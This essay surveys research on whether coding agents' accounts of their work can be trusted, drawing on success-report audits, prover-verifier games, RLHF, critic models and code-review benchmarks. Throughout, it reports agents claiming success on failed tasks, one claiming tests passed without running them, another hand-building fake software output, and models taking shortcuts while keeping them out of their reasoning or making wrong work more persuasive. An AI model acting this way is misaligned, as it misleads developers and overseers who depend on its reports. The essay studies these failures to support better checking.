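Many developers read only the part of an agent's account of its work that says whether the task is finished. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues tested whether that part was true in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). They took saved agent runs from two benchmarks, reran each benchmark's grading program on the agent's output, and compared the result with the agent's final message. Repeating the grading matters because a recorded failure may be the benchmark's mistake, in which case the agent was right to report success.

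One of the benchmarks was Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table covers the 64 tasks that the researchers could regrade. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, and the final one assumes agents reported success whenever they succeeded.

| Model | Succeeded | Failed | Failures reported as successes | Reports of success that were true |
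|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 34 | 16 (47%) | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 51 | 32 (63%) | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28 | 35 | 11 (31%) | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 24 | 14 (58%) | 74% |

The newer version in each pair reported fewer of its failures as successes. The drop is clear for the two GPT models, but chance could explain the drop for Opus. Newer models don't always report failures more truthfully, since Claude Fable 5.1 reported more than half of its failures as successes. Its reports of success were still true about as often as those of GPT-6.1 Sol, because it failed less often. The runs came from a public leaderboard and used different settings, so small differences between models mean little.

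The other benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, consists of long professional tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. On 97 of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 55 false claims of success and the newer Sonnet 5.5 made four. About half of the older model's false claims were overstatements that did not involve a specific defect. Anyone who read the log could have caught these, because the agent typically said that every check had passed when its own figures were below the required level.

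Sediqin and colleagues call such a claim a lie, which they define as a false report, whether or not the agent knew it was false. What the agent knew makes no difference to someone deciding whether to merge the change, but it matters for preventing the next false report. If the agent didn't know that its work had failed, it needs better tests, and instructions to be honest won't help.

Another approach is to have software build the account from the action log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, break the user's request into requirements. For each one, their system records whether the agent acted as if it had met the requirement and whether the log contains evidence that it had. The system separates evidence in the agent's own text from outside evidence, such as command output, and must cite a specific log entry to mark a requirement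 as met. A language model then turns this record into prose. Human judges found the resulting explanations more faithful and more complete than those a model wrote directly from the log.

This would expose an agent like the one in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, which searched the test files without running them and then reported that all tests passed. It would help less with the date fix, because there the tests did run and pass. The system doesn't assess whether the agent's answer is right, and it wouldn't look for evidence that the fix works in summer unless somebody listed that as a requirement.

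### What the reasoning leaves out

An agent can describe its code accurately but leave out how it arrived at that code. Sediqin and colleagues also looked for runs on Agents' Last Exam in which an agent hadn't done the work to get its answer, and found 136 across the five main models. In most of these, the answer was correct but appeared in no command's output and in nothing the agent had read. In others, the agent had copied a value that it was supposed to compute. The researchers relied on the agent's own admission to classify only four of the runs. In one of the four, the agent admitted that it couldn't run the required software and had built results by hand to resemble the software's output.

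Researchers have studied omissions in reasoning traces mostly by adding hints to questions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic reported that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them.

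Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run was meant to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

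The 61% drop is in how often the words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model openly took. If the other two figures can be combined, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the traces for suspicious words would have thought the problem was going away.

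In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from a single comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

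Some models can also keep things out of their reasoning when told to. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better at controlling the content of its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

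A clean trace is therefore hard to interpret. If the agent writes that it will make the failing test pass by returning the expected value, the developer has learned something important. If the trace mentions no shortcut, the agent may have taken none or may have left it out, and the developer usually doesn't know enough about the model's training to say which is more likely. Training that makes traces tidier could also remove the signs of confusion that may have helped people in the exam experiment.

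### Predicting what the agent would do

Hints work as a test because the researchers plant the cause themselves. In ordinary use, nobody knows the true cause of what a model did, so there is nothing to compare its stated reason with. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, instead tests whether an explanation of what a model did helps a reader predict what it will do when the input changes. In one example, Google's Gemma model makes a coding error. If the names of the function's parameters caused the error, renaming them should prevent it.

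A developer could do the same with the date fix. If the agent used a five-hour offset because of an old comment in the file, it should stop doing so when the developer deletes the comment and reruns the task. If it used that offset because it treats New York as always five hours behind UTC, deleting the comment should make no difference. ExplainBench also relies on prediction, but its readers have to predict the patched program's behavior rather than the agent's.

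Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure. Their system ran each prompt 30 times, looked for unexpected behaviour and then ran five to 15 experiments to find the cause. Most experiments made a small edit to the prompt, and the system measured how much more or less often the behaviour occurred after each change. Repeated runs are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single changed answer may not be due to the edit.

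The researchers used the results to test how well another model could predict the effect of an edit. This model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, saw a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions could also use tools that read the first model's internal activity while it worked, but none of the three tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated whether one had led to the other.

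Reasoning traces can have the same gap. If a trace mentions the old comment and, a few lines later, the figure of five hours, a reader will naturally assume that the comment influenced the figure. The only way to test this is to run the agent again without the comment.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved, including on hint questions, which hadn't been part of their training. Training the models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results. It may therefore be easier to get a truthful answer to "Would you have used a different figure without that comment?" than to "Why did you do it this way?" This is still a guess for coding agents, because most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as a single coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story.

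The researchers are cautious even about explanations their own system writes. They call them "often compelling" but score predictors only on the measured results of the experiments. A developer can rarely run an hour-long agent task 30 times, so this kind of check is better suited to a recurring mistake than to a single pull request.

### What a developer can infer from the account alone

A report of success is some evidence that the change works, and its strength depends on how often the agent reports success when it has failed. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's changes that are good and $r$ the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it always reports success when it has succeeded, then

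$$\text{chance that a change reported as a success is good} = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,r}$$

Suppose that 80% of an agent's changes are good. At Claude Opus 5.5's rate on Terminal-Bench ($r = 0.25$), a report of success raises the chance that a change is good to 94%. At Claude Fable 5.1's rate ($r = 0.58$), the chance rises only to 87%.

The report is even less useful for silent defects. An agent that doesn't know about summer time will report success every time it makes this mistake, so $r$ is 1 and the chance stays at 80%. A report of success could reassure a developer mostly in cases where the agent would have noticed if something had gone wrong.

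Developers should probably give an agent's report of failure more weight than its claim of success. If an agent reports that a test still fails or that it couldn't run the program, the developer should believe it and look there first, unless agents often report failure after succeeding, which Sediqin and colleagues didn't measure.

Specific statements are useful even when the developer doesn't trust the agent, because they are quick to check. The developer can confirm "All tests pass" with one command, and "I added a test for the 31 March sale" with a glance at the diff. When a description leaves out a change, the developer has no statement to check. This was the problem in more than a fifth of the faulty descriptions that Gong and colleagues sorted. To find omitted changes, the developer has to go through the list of changed files and check whether the description accounts for each one.

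A developer can treat the agent's reasons as suggestions about what to test. If the agent says it chose a five-hour offset because New York is five hours behind UTC, the developer can check that claim without knowing whether it was the real reason for the choice. A time-zone table will show that the claim is false for more than half of the year.

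## Training models to be checked, approved or criticised

A developer can choose how much an agent writes, but the company that trains the underlying model has more influence over the kind of text it produces. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. In 2024, researchers tried rewarding models for winning people's approval, for writing solutions that a weaker model could check, and for criticising code.

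### Rewarding approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Having people rate every output during training would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried a task-specific reward that predicted how people would judge such arguments, and a general reward that predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

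In a programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings for this task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of each problem's roughly 34 tests. People who checked programs in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so passing two was a rough substitute for their approval.

People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

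| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

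Training hardly improved correctness. For the programs, approvals and wrong judgements rose by almost the same amount, so if the share of correct programs stayed level, nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, wrong judgements rose more than approvals did, so people must also have rejected more correct answers. This is worse than a general shift towards leniency, because people became less able to tell correct work from incorrect work. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't stopped trying.

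After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the tests a student wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. They were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on testing and less on reading. In the reading task, the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent. Contradictions seemed to put people on guard in the experiment with the fictional model Theta, so training that removes contradictions but not errors takes away a useful warning.

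A little arithmetic shows why a reward for approval can have this effect. If $a$ is the share of outputs that are correct, and people accept a share $H$ of the correct ones and $F$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{approval} = aH + (1-a)F$$

Training can raise approval by raising the share of outputs that are correct ($a$), the approval rate for correct outputs ($H$) or the approval rate for wrong ones ($F$). Correcting a wrong output raises its chance of approval by only $H - F$. That difference was about six percentage points for people who saw only the answers to the physics, chemistry and mathematics exam questions, so training a model on their approval would have rewarded correct answers only slightly more than wrong ones. Raising $F$ increases approval most when $a$ is low, so the incentive to make wrong outputs persuasive is strongest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

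However, the evidence from this experiment is now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Their article doesn't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

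Despite the bugs, the human judgements still show that people accepted more of the wrong programs when those programs passed simple tests and were hard to read, whatever produced them. But the figures are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

The reward for passing two simple tests still illustrates a problem for coding agents, since the date fix would earn full marks if the reward checked only the 31 March sale.

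Merging is another form of approval that only loosely indicates correctness. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code in early 2025. Maintainers accepted 83.8%, but 45.1% of the accepted ones needed further changes, most often bug fixes. An agent rewarded for every merge would get the same reward whether or not the pull request had needed further changes.

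### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

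The researchers therefore set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score solutions, using problems with known answers, so that correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones.
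2. They trained the prover to play two roles, which it took on according to its prompt. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

The next round began with a fresh verifier, whose training examples included solutions from earlier provers. A trick that had worked on the last verifier was therefore less likely to work again, so the prover in the sneaky role needed a new one. In the version that worked best, any solution that scored below average got a reward of −1. Any other solution was rewarded by its margin above the average if the answer suited the role, and penalised by the same amount if it didn't.

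The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful role's correct solutions and rejects incorrect solutions, even when another model of the same kind has made the incorrect ones as convincing as it can. In the terms used for code review, $H$ should be close to 1 and $F$ close to 0, with $F$ measured on deliberately misleading work. A persuasive style can raise $H$ but does not lower $F$.

People played no part in the training, but the researchers tested whether it helped them judge solutions. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so they couldn't become more accurate just by accepting more of them. As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful role's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been on solutions from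 before the game, although the model now solved many more problems.

Making the prover's work clearer limited its accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model rewarded solely for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as 60% and 80%. The prover therefore failed twice as often, and few developers would choose such an agent just because its work is easier to read.

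The sneaky role's mistakes also became subtler. One problem states that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, a sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, one wrongly made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75 for her father's age. The date fix has the same kind of flaw, since it subtracts correctly but uses the wrong number of hours. People did worse at judging later sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. The participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

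A very small verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. This is a reason to be cautious about using another copy of the same model to check a coding agent's work.

The method would be harder to apply to code because the researchers had a known answer to every problem, while for most software the nearest equivalent is a set of tests. If the tests miss a defect, the game would count the faulty change as correct and reward the helpful role for making it convincing. Even a solution that is easy to check may not describe how the model reached its answer, so this training doesn't make explanations faithful.

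### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn the working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee tried this with small models on similar mathematics problems. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of problems right alone and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%.

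This is a promising way to avoid the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge the translated solutions any better, which is the more important question. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

The translator must also keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and here it was wrong 43% of the time. The method therefore depends on the verifier, because a translator that wrote equally clear solutions for right and wrong answers would resemble the model that defended every exam answer. A coding agent that finishes a change and then writes a tidy summary of it is in a similar position.

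### Training a critic

A company can also train a model to look for faults in work instead of explaining why it is right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in code review, then ranked several critiques of the faulty code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. The reward therefore still came from human approval, but the people ranking the critiques usually knew about at least one real bug.

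CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors working without it, and raters preferred its critiques of those bugs to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compared critiques that people wrote with and without CriticGPT's help on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who started from nothing, and raters preferred the assisted critiques 60.4% of the time. The paper describes this as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without help 60% of the time, but the figure measures which critique raters preferred, not how many bugs people found.

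CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. People working with it did so less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than people working alone. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best. Contractors commonly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so faults that CriticGPT missed may often have gone unnoticed.

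Every piece of code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so they couldn't show how often people would wrongly reject good code. A smaller test came closer to measuring whether critiques help people tell correct code from incorrect code. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running either. Critiques didn't significantly help them. The critic was an early version that was itself poor at finding the bugs in these solutions.

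### A claim that one input can settle

A developer can check a criticism such as "line 40 fails on an empty list" by running the function on an empty list. The claim "the function handles its inputs correctly" is much harder to check, because it covers every possible input, including those the developer hasn't tested.

CriticGPT's sample critiques include some comments that a developer can test and some that are too vague to test. In one sample, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path began with that text. One comment in the critique was that files in a similarly named folder would also pass this check, which a developer can confirm in a minute by trying a file in `/safedir2`. Another was that opening files only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", which gives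 the developer nothing to try. The researchers acknowledge that the critique overstates some of the issues in this code.

By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile when $p \times q \times L > C$. Suppose acting on a valid criticism saves 300 minutes of later work. If a comment takes two minutes to test and the test always settles it, testing is worthwhile if more than one comment in 150 is valid. If a vaguer comment takes 25 minutes to investigate and the developer would find the fault only 60% of the time, more than about one in seven must be valid. A critic can therefore be wrong quite often and still be useful, if its comments are easy to test and concern faults that matter.

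A critic can also test its own comments before reporting them, much as the auditing agent built for ExplainBench tests a patch. But if the critic finds nothing, the developer gets only another general assurance, and how far they can rely on it depends on how many faults the critic usually misses.

### Plausible but invalid comments

Newer AI reviewers also raise a lot of objections that developers don't accept. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues of 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. Developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews, mainly because they contained false alarms, were redundant or out of scope, or didn't fit what the developer intended.

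CRJudgeBench tests whether another AI model could filter out invalid comments first. It contains 1,199 review comments from Python projects on GitHub. Experts judged 764 of them technically sound and 435 invalid. Each model worked as an agent that could search the project before deciding. The table shows results on the 359 comments reserved for testing, with discrimination and acceptance bias calculated from the published rates. The researchers trained Sentinel specifically for this task.

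| | Sound comments accepted | Invalid comments caught | Discrimination, $d'$ | Acceptance bias, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 98.7% | 37.7% | 1.91 | −1.27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% | 1.41 | −1.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 1.02 | −1.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% | 0.61 | −1.63 |

All four models leaned heavily towards accepting comments, much as people leaned towards accepting AI-written assertions. Training made Sentinel less lenient and better at telling valid comments from invalid ones, but it still accepted more than 60% of the invalid comments. Of the comments Sentinel rejected, 94% were invalid. Of those it accepted, 74% were valid, only modestly better than the 64% of all test comments that were valid. A developer could reasonably hide the comments that Sentinel rejects, but would still have to check the rest.

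These figures may not carry over to AI-written reviews. The researchers excluded comments from accounts they identified as bots, and only 65 of the 435 invalid comments were real mistakes by human reviewers. They made the other 370 by altering valid comments, for example by changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used", changing the name of a function, or attaching the comment to the wrong piece of code. Mistakes in real reviews may be more complicated than these. Sentinel's training data also included the same kinds of alterations, which may explain part of its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The benchmark also didn't test whether filtering comments helps people find more faults.

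In its current guidance for Claude Code, Anthropic recommends having a separate agent review a finished change. The reviewer gets the diff and the criteria for judging it, but not the reasoning behind the change, so the original agent's explanation can't sway the review. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even when the work is sound, and recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. This should reduce trivial comments, but the reviewer could still be wrong about what affects correctness.

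### Showing test output instead of reporting success

In the same guidance, Anthropic tells users to have Claude show evidence that its work succeeded, such as "the test output, the command it ran and what it returned", instead of just reporting success. Anthropic explains that reviewing evidence is faster than repeating the check and also works for sessions the developer didn't watch.

This is sensible advice, but the guidance includes no measurements of how many faults developers find with and without test output, or how many harmless changes they reject. The audit of agents' success reports offers some indirect support, since a developer who saw the figures behind Claude Sonnet 4.6's overstatements would have had a good chance of noticing the overstatements, though busy developers might not read the figures.

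The output should also come directly from the action log, because a result the agent retypes in its final summary is still only the agent's account.

Claude Code can also run a check automatically and keep the agent working until the check passes. A user can write the check as a script, called a Stop hook, though Claude Code overrides the hook after it has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row. The developer doesn't have to read anything, but the hook only catches faults that the script tests for.

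A direct experiment would give developers the same finished changes, some of them faulty, with either a statement that the tests had passed, the real test output, or that output and a list of the cases it covered. The faulty changes should include silent defects, because the statement and the output are both accurate for those. In the billing example, the list might be more useful than the output, because a developer could notice that it contained no summer dates.
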